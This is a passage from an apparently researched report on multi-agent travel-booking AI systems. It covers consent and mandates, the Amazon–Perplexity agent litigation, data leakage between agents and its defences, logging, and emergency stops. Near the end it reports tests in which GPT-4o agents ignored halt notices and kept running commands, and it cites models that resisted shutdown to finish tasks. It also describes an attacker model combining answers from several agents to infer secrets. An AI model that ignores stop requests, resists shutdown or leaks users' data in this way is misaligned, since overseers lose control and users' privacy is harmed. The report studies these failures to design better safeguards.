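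One mandate per trip is a reasonable compromise. The user could add a narrow standing permission for bookings where a mistake is cheap to correct, such as hotels under €150 a night with free cancellation.

A single broad "yes" can't cover all four permissions. A user can authorise a wide range of contracts at once, but consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, so "use my data however you need to" isn't valid consent, even if the user means it.

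#### Vague instructions

A request like "Find somewhere nice near the conference centre, not too expensive" is enough for the hotel agent to search, since searching doesn't commit the user to anything, but not to book. Before the hotel agent reserves a room, the coordinating agent should turn the request into limits the user can confirm, such as three nights, within a kilometre of the centre, at most €450 and free cancellation.

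The system should keep the user's original words as well as the signed limits. If the agent turned "not too expensive" into €900 and the user approved it without much thought, the signature alone would suggest that the user wanted an expensive hotel. The original words show where the misunderstanding began and help the provider find similar errors affecting other customers.

When the user's instruction doesn't specify whether something is allowed, the narrower reading is safer. Permission to book a hotel covers sending the guest's name, because the booking can't be made without it. It doesn't cover joining the hotel's loyalty scheme, even if membership would reduce the price by €20, because that is a separate contract and lets the hotel use the data for new purposes.

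#### A companion who never agreed

If a friend joins the trip, the user can agree to pay for the friend's ticket but can't consent to the use of the friend's data. The friend may have sent a passport number so the user could book a flight, without expecting five AI agents and several companies to receive it.

The GDPR doesn't apply to the user's purely personal activities, but it does apply to the company that runs the agents. That company needs its own legal basis for processing the friend's data and generally has to tell the friend that it has the data. A legitimate interest in making the booking may justify using the friend's name, but using information about a disability usually requires the friend's explicit consent.

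The coordinating agent could instead send the friend a link to enter their details directly with the airline, then report back only that the form is complete. If the friend is paying, they also need to approve their own payment mandate. The agents shouldn't buy the user's non-refundable ticket while the friend is still deciding, unless the user is willing to travel alone.

#### Withdrawal halfway

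Suppose the agents have reserved the hotel and the car, and the user then calls off the trip. The effect differs for each permission:

- Withdrawing authority to contract prevents new bookings but doesn't cancel existing ones. Under US agency law, a business that hasn't heard about the withdrawal can sometimes still rely on the earlier authority, so the agents should notify the suppliers.
- The user can withdraw authorisation for future payments. Under EU law, they generally can't revoke a payment once their bank has received the order.
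- Withdrawing consent to data processing doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The hotel may also be able to keep some data on another legal basis, such as a duty to retain invoices.

A signed mandate also remains usable until it expires, unless the companies checking it can find out that the user has withdrawn it. Any credential the payment agent received should therefore stop working when the coordinating agent's credential stops working. A later section explains how to revoke credentials quickly in an emergency.

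If the user withdrew every permission at once, the car agent could no longer cancel the car. "Stop the trip" should therefore end the authority to search, book and pay for bookings, but still let the hotel and car agents cancel existing reservations at a total cost of up to €25.

### When a service refuses an agent the user has authorised

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a person, which breached Amazon's terms of service.

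In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even when customers had given theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later. On 4 August, the appeals court lifted the ban.

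The appeals court's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon's claim against Perplexity would probably fail. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

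The ruling does not establish a general right to use agents. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes it as a preliminary assessment that left open claims based on contract and other law. The outcome could also differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. In the example trip, a travel company would probably run the hotel agent on its own servers, and the August ruling would then protect the company much less than it protected Perplexity.

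MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September. The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The wording suggests that users are at risk too, because they are parties to that contract and could presumably lose their accounts.

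Amazon argues that agents should identify themselves and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. The appeals court, however, wrote that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws.

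Amazon has a good argument for disclosure, since a merchant that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent can't ask for a mandate or send an unclear order back to the user. But if merchants automatically block agents that disclose themselves, companies that make agents have a reason to hide them. A general disclosure rule would be easier to defend if merchants had to judge agents by their conduct instead of excluding all except their own. Amazon doesn't reject common rules altogether, since one of its employees is a vice-chair of the FIDO Alliance's group on agent identity.

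Before the user signs the mandates, the coordinating agent should check whether each supplier accepts agents and leave those that don't off the list of merchants. If the best flight is with an airline that bans agents, as United Airlines does, the hotel and car agents can still make their reservations first. The coordinating agent then gives the user the flight details and a link, and the user buys the ticket themselves.

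## Limiting the data each agent receives

The agents that book the trip together need the user's name, travel dates, passport number and a way to pay, but no single agent needs all of these. A company must have consent or another legal basis to process personal data, and data minimisation then limits how much of it each agent and company should receive.

### What data protection law requires

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a company must have a clear purpose for collecting personal data and must keep to it. Under its data minimisation principle, the company may process only the data that purpose requires. The UK's version of the law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", as quoted in *Data protection and privacy risks* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

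The second principle offers little protection if the purpose is vague. If a travel company's purpose is "helping users travel", almost any data could be relevant. If the purpose is "booking a room for 3 to 6 May", the hotel agent needs a name, the dates and any room requirements, but not details of last year's trips.

In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO warns that companies may define purposes too broadly so that an open-ended agent can do anything. It also says they shouldn't give agents access to data just because it might be useful later. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report isn't formal guidance. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should have at the start. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose, and some suggested widening access once the agent had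 proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents more context from the start because it helps them learn and personalise their work. Choosing in advance is fairly easy for a trip with known steps.

The summary of the ICO's *Tech futures* report lists the unintended inference of sensitive data as a risk. For example, a request for a kosher or halal meal suggests the traveller's religion, and the GDPR gives data about religion special protection. The flight agent needs the request to order the meal, but using it to choose a neighbourhood for the hotel would be a new purpose.

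*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends giving agents access on a "need to know" basis and minimising data for each operation as well as for the whole job. For example, an agent that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and an agent that sends the email needs the name but doesn't have to analyse the text. Iglesias notes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that companies must also design and document their data flows.

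### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of data should be judged by the norms of the setting the data came from. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes those norms by four features: the context, the sender and receiver, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be passed on.

Suppose the user tells the hotel that they use a wheelchair so that they get a suitable room. Sharing that fact is appropriate in this setting. If the hotel agent passes the same fact to the car rental firm, which uses it to set an insurance price, this breaks the norms under which the user shared it. The words are identical in both messages, so a filter with a fixed list of private terms would have to block both or allow both.

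The theory also covers data that isn't secret. Many people know the user's home address, and colleagues know when the user is travelling. A company that receives both knows when the home will be empty.

### Which agent needs which data

For the example trip, the data could be divided like this. A dash means that the agent doesn't need the data.

| Data | Coordinating agent | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Car agent | Payment agent | Calendar agent |
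|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | – | At booking, if the airline requires it | – | – | – | – |
| Card | – | – | – | – | One-time token | – |
| Home address | – | – | – | If the rental contract requires it | Billing address, if the bank checks it | – |
| Calendar | Whether the dates are free | Travel dates | Nights | Pick-up and return times | – | The relevant days |
| Dietary or medical needs | – | Meal choice | Room requirements | Adapted controls | – | – |
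| Budget | €1,170 in total | €600 | €450 | €120 | The three limits | – |

The coordinating agent directs the other agents but needs little of the user's sensitive data. A separate program can hold the user's profile and send each field directly to the agent that needs it. The coordinating agent still reads anything sensitive in the original request, such as "I need a room for a wheelchair user", but it can leave that sentence out of its messages to the flight and payment agents.

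The hotel agent should receive the requirement ("step-free room, wide bathroom door") but not the diagnosis behind it. Disclosing the budget can cost the user money, even though it isn't especially private. If a hotel chain runs the hotel agent and learns that the user would pay €450, it has less reason to offer a room for €380. In that case, the coordinating agent should ask for prices and compare them with the budget without disclosing it.

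#### A calendar that gives no reasons

Suppose the user has a hospital appointment at 9:00 on 7 May. The coordinating agent only needs to know which return flights would work. It can send three possible flights to the calendar agent, which replies that the first two fit, without mentioning the appointment.

Deleting the word "hospital" from a full calendar would still leave the pattern of busy times, which can reveal the reason for them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point this out in *MNC*, using a similar scheduling example. Someone who is unavailable every third Tuesday for half a year may be having medical treatment. An agent that is allowed to ask about any date could also rebuild the calendar one question at a time, so the calendar agent should limit questions to the period of the trip.

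#### A token in place of the card number

Under AP2, the payment agent receives a token for one purchase instead of the card number. Someone who finds the €600 token in a log or another agent's memory can't use it at a different shop, whereas a card number would work for years.

The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for the user's identity too, both between the parts of an agent system and for outside services that require a login. The tokens make it harder for those services to link the user's actions into a profile. They are less useful for travel, since an airline has to know who is flying.

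### What leaks between agents

The coordinating agent may send the user's passport number to the car agent, even if the final report to the user contains only "Your trip is booked". *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often such hidden leaks occur.

They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a store of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which the task requires about three. Two experts in the field decided which ones were necessary. A leak is the appearance of any unnecessary fact in one of seven channels:

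- the final output
- messages between agents
- data sent to tools
- data returned by tools
- shared memory
- system logs
- files and other stored results

The researchers ran every scenario on each of five models, all older than today's best, once with a single agent and once with a coordinating agent and one sub-agent. After excluding timeouts and incomplete recordings, they had 4,979 pairs of runs. They measured three of the seven channels at this scale: the final output, messages and shared memory.

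Data leaked through the final output in 27.2% of the two-agent runs, through messages between agents in 68.8%, and through shared memory in 46.7%. Counting all three channels, the two-agent systems leaked data in 68.9% of runs. Single agents leaked data through their final output more often (43.2%), so dividing the work seemed to help when only that channel was counted. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinating agents had more structured instructions, which may explain part of this improvement.

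| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output but a leak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The paper describes the 41.7% figure as the share of violations that a check of the output misses, but it is a share of all runs. The check misses about 60% of the runs that leaked, because their output was clean. GPT-4o, for example, was fairly careful in what it told the user, but it leaked data in messages between copies of itself in more than three-quarters of its runs.

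An auditor who can watch only one of the three channels should choose the messages, because almost every run that leaked data had a leak there. Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through the messages or the output. This pattern may not hold for agents that keep memories for months, because an old memory can expose data in a later job whose messages leak nothing.

#### How to read the 68.8%

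El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark can count a run as a leak even if nobody outside the system sees the data. They distinguish a breach of the minimisation rule, an increased risk of exposure, and an actual disclosure to someone unauthorised, and their benchmark mainly measures the first. They argue that such oversharing may break data protection law by itself, but they also call the legal status of messages between agents an open question. It also matters who runs the agents. If one company runs all five sub-agents, an unnecessary fact in a message may stay on its servers, but if the hotel chain runs the hotel agent, the message sends that fact to another company.

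The leak rate also depends heavily on the scenarios. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without any attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. The main scenarios without attacks had a 69.3% leak rate, slightly above the main average, so the agents overshared even without an attacker. Something else about the tasks must therefore explain the gap between the two tests, though the paper attributes it to the attacks in half of the main scenarios.

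In 82% of the detected leaks, an agent had paraphrased the fact rather than copied a number or name, for example by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code. Finding these paraphrases required another language model as a judge. On a separate test set, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed that 94 were leaks.

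The researchers also tested two other channels, outside tools and logs, in 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unnecessary data to tools in 62% to 86% of the scenarios. Such data appeared in logs even more often, because the logs also recorded the agents' reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most careful model in the main test, leaked data to tools in 74% of these scenarios and into logs in 85%.

### When harmless answers reveal a secret together

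A fact can leak even if every agent follows the table above. Suppose the hotel agent says that the user wants a refrigerator in the room, the flight agent says that the user is carrying needles in their hand luggage, and the calendar agent says that the user must eat at fixed times. Each detail is unremarkable by itself, but someone who has all three may guess that the user has diabetes.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this kind of combined leakage in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They divided data among several agents so that none could work out the secret alone. In one example, the first agent links customer numbers to names, the second links them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that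 he is probably worried about his heart.

The attacker was itself an AI model, Qwen3-32B, which put its questions to the agents one at a time. The 119 scenarios also included harmless questions that needed the same kind of combination. Without a special defence, agents based on Qwen3-32B stopped the attacker in 31% of sensitive cases. The researchers then tried two defences:

- In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent considers what the questioner may already know and could infer from the next answer.
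- In the collaborative defence, the agents share their records of earlier questions and answers and vote on each new question. A single vote against answering blocks it.

| Agents' model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| | Collaborative | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 34.1% | 65.9% |
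| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| | Collaborative | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | None | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| | Collaborative | 88.0% | 66.3% |

The theory-of-mind defence protected the most secrets with every model, but agents based on Qwen and Gemini treated too many questions as suspicious and answered 12 to 13 percentage points fewer harmless ones. The collaborative defence avoided that loss, but it requires several agents to vote on every question and gives each agent the answers the others have given. This brings the data together in more places, although the defence is meant to stop data from being combined. For the trip, it would be safer to keep the shared record in one program that no outside company runs.

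A stronger model may need less help. When Patil and colleagues gave GPT-5 only a list of sensitive combinations and the history of questions, it protected 92.1% of secrets and answered 64.0% of harmless questions.

These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask, which a real attacker would have to find. In the example trip, however, the data comes together without an attack, because the coordinating agent receives every sub-agent's report as part of its normal work. Keeping those reports short ("room booked, requirements met") limits what anyone who compromises that agent could learn.

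#### Do small leaks grow along a chain?

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined a chain of N agents that each hold an independent secret. Let εᵢ be the most that agent i's own output may reveal about its secret, measured as mutual information. They prove that the final output reveals at most

2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

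about all the secrets together. With five agents, the first agent's leak counts 16 times as much as the last one's. If every agent leaks at most ε, the limit is 31ε.

This upper limit seems much too high. If the agents' public inputs contain nothing about the secrets, a later agent can only pass on or lose what it received about the first agent's secret. The total is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five equal leaks. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that leakage grew with chain length in their experiments. One possible reason is that real secrets are related, as a traveller's diet, medication and appointments often are. Later agents can repeat whatever an early agent discloses, so it makes sense to remove surplus data at the first handoff.

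### Where to enforce the limits

Instructing agents to protect privacy works better for some models than others. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls contained unnecessary personal data. All three models included the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks in the email. With explicit privacy instructions and examples, the rate fell to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B.

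Software outside the model can enforce data limits in several places. The studies below measure leakage in different ways, so the rows are not a ranking of the methods.

| Where the limit applies | Leakage without and with it | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before data leaves the user's device | Irrelevant sensitive content fell to 10.1% of the original amount | About 95% of the elements the task needs remained; no live tasks |
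| In calls to tools | A privacy cost score fell by 81% to 92% | 16 of 20 tasks still worked from start to finish |
| In messages and memory, by masking data | 31.5% of cases → 2.4% | Success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |
| In messages and memory, by disclosure contract | Attackers' advantage fell from 32.6 to 3.5 percentage points | Success rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Separate memories | Not measured | Not measured |

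#### Filters on the user's device

An agent that operates a browser often sends the whole page and anything else on the screen to a model on a remote server, so an agent comparing flights could also send a message from the user's doctor. Yu and colleagues built a filter that runs on the user's device and scores how sensitive each page element is and how necessary it is for the task. The filter removes unnecessary elements, replaces necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders, and sends the rest.

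The filter was tested on 662 pairs of a task and a page from shopping, Reddit and Gmail sites, with passwords, login codes and private notifications added to the pages. It blocked more than 99.9% of the added items and kept 99.3% of the buttons and input fields the tasks needed. When general-purpose models did the scoring instead, 19% to 31% of the irrelevant sensitive content got through, and the largest model let through the most.

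However, no agent had to complete a task using the filtered pages. An agent could have every button it needs and still fail because the filter removed the sentence saying that the fare excludes luggage. The filter also treats each page separately, so several pages together can still reveal something that no single page does.

#### Rewritten calls to tools

Li and Xu's program checks the data an agent is about to send to a tool, then removes it, makes it less precise, replaces it or shortens it. To measure the effect, it adds up a cost for every item of personal data it detects:

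privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Each item of data sent to a tool gets a score for unnecessary disclosure. The score is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4, multiplied by the tool's exposure and then by 0 if the tool needs the item or 1 if it doesn't. Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data protection contract. Suppose an agent requests a forecast by sending the full address of a cancer hospital to an outside weather service that has no such contract. The hospital's name scores 4, the street 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. If the program replaces the address with "New York, NY", the total is 0 and the forecast is the same.

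The reduction of 81% to 92% comes from 307 calls by three models. It covers only the data the program detected, and the program's standard version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. A slower version found 74%. Li and Xu also report that all the rewritten calls remained valid, but a valid call can still lack information the task needs. When they ran 20 tasks on simulated services, four failed, all because the program had removed an address from a request for directions.

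Travel kept by far the most personal data after rewriting, because airlines need real names. For the trip, the program would be more useful for searches than for bookings, since the hotel agent can search by district and date without the guest's name, and the flight agent can compare fares without a passport number.

#### Disclosure contracts between agents

In AgentLeak, a filter on the final output cut leakage there from 48% to 1% but left leakage between agents at 31%. Filtering the messages between agents addresses those remaining leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues then applied the same kind of masking to messages and shared memory in 120 scenarios, and the table shows the results. Most of the failures it caused were in tasks where one agent needed another's data. In a different set of 50 scenarios, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%.

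Xu and colleagues propose contracts that permit specific disclosures. For the hotel booking, a contract could look like this:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Book a room for 3 to 6 May |
| Recipient | Hotel agent |
| Permitted data | Guest's name, nights, room requirements |
| Lifetime | Until the hotel confirms |
| May pass on to | The hotel |
| May save to memory | No |

The application first prepares several messages, from a full explanation to a short confirmation. It rejects those that break the contract or don't contain enough information for the job, and sends the least revealing of the rest. A monitoring program then checks each attempt to forward, log or save the message. If the hotel agent writes a new message based on the first, the same or stricter limits apply to it.

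In 600 runs with three small models, attackers tried to guess the private facts from the agents' internal records. With unrestricted sharing, the best attacker was right 32.6 percentage points more often than someone who saw only the public result. With contracts, that advantage was 3.5 points. Task success also rose, which is surprising, but short, fixed-format messages without the monitoring produced most of the gain (52.8%). Small models may work better with less text, so the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

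The contracts make the most difference after a message is delivered. Xu and colleagues compared them with a program that only rewrites messages, using the same text for both. With rewriting alone, agents could carry out 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or saving the message, compared with 0.4% under the contracts. Permitted messages arrived 99.6% of the time. The protection covers only channels the monitor controls. Once the data is on the hotel chain's own computers, the travel company has to rely on a legal contract.

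Some tasks can't be done with a harmless summary. In 400 such cases, agents that shared data without restriction succeeded 86.5% of the time and exposed forbidden data in 58.4%. Contracts alone reduced success to 68.4% and exposure to 4.2%. When the agents could also send the private data to a trusted program that returned only the result, success rose to 80.4% and exposure fell to 1.6%. A car rental firm could use such a program to confirm that a driver is over 25 without learning the date of birth.

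A stricter version, which kept a running total of what all the messages revealed, reduced the attackers' advantage in the main test to 2.6 points, but here too task success fell, from 56.7% to 47.3%.

#### Separate memories

If all the agents share one memory, the car agent can read what the hotel agent saved about the user's health. The AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, case and user, and keeping only general rules in the shared part. It also suggests switching off permanent memory for risky subtasks and regularly deleting old entries and unneeded login details.

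AgentLeak measured how often agents put unnecessary data in shared memory (46.7%), but not how much separating that memory would help. Separation should at least prevent accidental reuse, such as agents drawing on a user's private trip to a clinic in June when they plan the next conference. The drawback is that the user may have to state a preference for aisle seats twice unless it goes into the common part of the memory.

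Even with all these limits, agents may still reach data they were not meant to use.

### Logs and reviewers also receive data

Tracing errors, checking approvals and warning users about hidden disclosures all depend on detailed records. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to account for how they use personal data. But a log that keeps every message in full brings together the data that the other limits keep separate.

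Designers can reduce the conflict by logging what happened to the data without logging the data itself. For example, a log entry could be "passport number sent to the airline at 22:21, for booking 4". They might also store a hash of the number, the kind of short code AP2 uses to identify an offer, so that investigators can check later that it was the right number. The hash has to depend on a secret key that the company keeps elsewhere, because a computer can try all one billion nine-digit numbers in seconds and find the one that matches an ordinary hash.

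The AEPD recommends that logs contain only what traceability and security require, with pseudonyms instead of names and a deletion date. When several services share a component, such as a language model, that component should record only each request's source and type. Each service then keeps the content in its own log, under its own rules. The agents' reasoning needs particular attention because it often contained private facts in AgentLeak's smaller test.

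The right retention period depends on what each record is for. A travel company might choose periods like these, though tax and consumer law could require others:

| Record | Why keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tokens | Completing the purchase | Once the payment has settled |
| Full messages between agents | Finding the cause of an error | 30 days after the trip |
| Approval records, mandates and receipts | Disputes over payments | When the period for disputes ends |
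| Invoices | Tax | When the legal duty to keep them ends |
| Error counts without names | Measuring reliability | No fixed date |

If the user reports a problem, the company should suspend deletion for that trip, or the evidence may disappear during the investigation. Deleting messages after 30 days also limits what the company can discover. If an attacker plants an instruction in March and nobody notices until June, the messages showing how it spread will be gone. A company could keep a small random sample of messages for longer, with names and sensitive details removed.

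Reviewers catch more errors when they have more facts, but each reviewer is another recipient of the user's data and should have its own column in the table of fields and agents. A reviewer often needs only a fact about the data. Before a hotel cancellation, for example, ordinary software can confirm to the reviewer that the booking belongs to this user and that cancelling is free, without sharing the guest's name, address or reason for travelling.

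These limits should not apply to the user, because the data is theirs. An approval screen should show the user exactly what an agent is about to disclose and to whom, since "share guest details with the hotel" could mean sharing a name or a medical history.

Staff need the original text for some investigations. If the hotel agent misread "no stairs" as "no preference", they can't find the mistake from a log entry that contains only "room requirements sent". The company can encrypt the full messages, let staff open them only for a reported problem, and record who opened them. The ICO points out that splitting work among specialised agents may improve accuracy but can make it harder to tell what data a system uses and where it makes decisions. Each extra agent also adds a recipient of the data and another set of records to protect.

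## Stopping a chain that is already running

Suppose the hotel agent has reserved the room and the payment agent has just sent the airline the €600 order. A colleague then writes that the conference may move to another week, and the user clicks "stop". An emergency stop should bring the trip to a safe state, in which the agents do no further harm and the user can find out which steps are unfinished. The user can't tell whether the trip has reached that state just because the screen says "stopped".

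### Five levels of stop

| Stop | What it reaches | How fast it acts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The next steps of one workflow | At the software's next check | Tools already at work, parallel branches, holds that expire |
| Cancel a task | One agent's task | When the agent's software responds, if it does | Sub-agents, orders already sent |
| Revoke credentials | Every service that checks them | At the next check, or when they expire | Accepted orders, the agent's own reasoning |
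| Cut network access | All traffic from the agent's computer | Almost at once | Agents on other computers, accepted orders |
| Halt every copy | All the provider's running agents | Depends on how many places they run in | Other companies' agents, accepted orders |

How quickly a pause takes effect depends on when the software checks for it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs an agent, compares checking once per step with checking before every tool starts and every new request to the model. Checking once per step adds less overhead, but a tool can still start after the user clicks pause and before the next check. The extra checks are worth having for an agent that makes payments.

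Cancelling a task is often only a request. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) reviewed the stop functions of seven frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, the recipient tries to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, the recipient may ignore the request. The version of CrewAI they reviewed had no stop function, only limits on time and number of rounds.

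How quickly revocation works depends on how services check credentials. If the airline's payment processor checks every token with the issuer, a revoked token fails at its next use, but no payments go through when the issuer is offline. If the processor checks only the signature and expiry time, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. The flight token described earlier lasts ten minutes, so the agent could keep using it for almost ten minutes after it is revoked. A compromise is to issue tokens that last 30 seconds and renew them until somebody stops the trip.

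Revocation also has to reach the sub-agents. In the design Blycha and colleagues propose, revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. This wouldn't help if the flight agent had saved the user's airline password, because the password doesn't derive from the mandate. The user would have to change the password.

Cutting network access can be very fast. Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware, which is separate from the computer running the agent, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. But cutting access also prevents the hotel agent from cancelling the room, so someone else needs a way to cancel it.

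Stopping every copy makes sense when the fault is in the model or the software, since the same fault may affect every customer. But it also interrupts trips that are going well, and it may not be easy. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, notes that large models run in data centres around the world, and that companies design these centres to keep working when one part fails.

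### What outlives the coordinating agent

The coordinating agent and its sub-agents are usually separate programs. Ending the coordinating agent prevents new instructions, but the car agent already has its instructions, a credential and perhaps an order waiting in a queue. If the hotel chain runs the hotel agent, the travel company can't end that program.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case close to the trip. An agent has made a reservation with one provider and placed a message in another worker's queue. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. All three signals are accurate, yet the worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

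In the small test suite, an action scheduled earlier was still accepted in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew its authority at the source. The action was rejected in two runs where the receiving service also refused the old authority. The airline and the payment companies therefore have to take part in the stop, because they are the last to handle the order.

Asking each service whether it has finished isn't enough either. One may report an empty queue just before it sends a message, and another may do the same just before that message arrives. Zhu and Wang solve this by matching every message sent with a record of what happened to it. If the coordinating agent's log for the trip contains three orders, the stop is complete only when the system has a record of what happened to each one.

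A sub-agent may also be working for other people. If a hotel agent serves 50 customers, the travel company should withdraw the hotel agent's authority for this trip and leave the other 49 customers' bookings alone.

#### Stopping one agent or all of them

Zhan and colleagues measured the losses from stopping too little or too much work. In 42 runs, one agent produced faulty data that other agents used, and the researchers then sent an alert naming the source. They compared A2A's own controls with Airlock, their system for finding and blocking the affected work.

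| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pausing all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking only the routes to harmful actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 runs because other agents had already read its output. Emptying the queue of pending actions wouldn't have solved this. When the alert came in the researchers' workflow tests, 76 harmful actions were still preventable, but agents had issued only one of them, so the other 75 weren't in the queue yet. Airlock records which agent read what, so it can also find agents that are about to act on the bad data.

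The alert won't always name the source of the fault. In 36 further runs, Airlock received only a report of a later symptom and began containing the fault there. This was enough in 27 runs. In the other nine, the error came from the original plan, and harmful actions got through on other branches in all of them. If the user complains about a hotel in the wrong month, stopping only the hotel agent leaves the flight and car agents with the same wrong month. The system should trace the date back to the coordinating agent's message and stop everything that depends on it.

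### Asking a running agent to stop

It would be simpler if an airline or a server could stop an agent by telling it to. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, published in June. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands.

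In 20 runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could realistically put it. In another 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation. None of the 40 runs stopped. After the notice, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They mentioned the notice in all 20 runs where it was a message in the conversation, but in none where it was in the command output. All 20 runs without a notice finished normally.

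The models are old, and with only 40 runs, the true rate of stopping could be as high as about 9%. The job was also short and harmless, so an agent that ran two more read-only commands and then reported the halt may have been finishing up rather than defying the request. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Some models do stop, then, but a traveller can't tell which model the hotel chain is currently using.

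Munirathinam also tried a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt notice appeared in a tool result. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 (23%) when the agents themselves decided whether to stop. Once the program detects the notice, it always ends a loop it controls, so the 120 successes mainly show that the software worked. The program has no effect on an agent running outside that loop.

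Munirathinam also cites tests in which some models actively resisted shutdown to finish their task.

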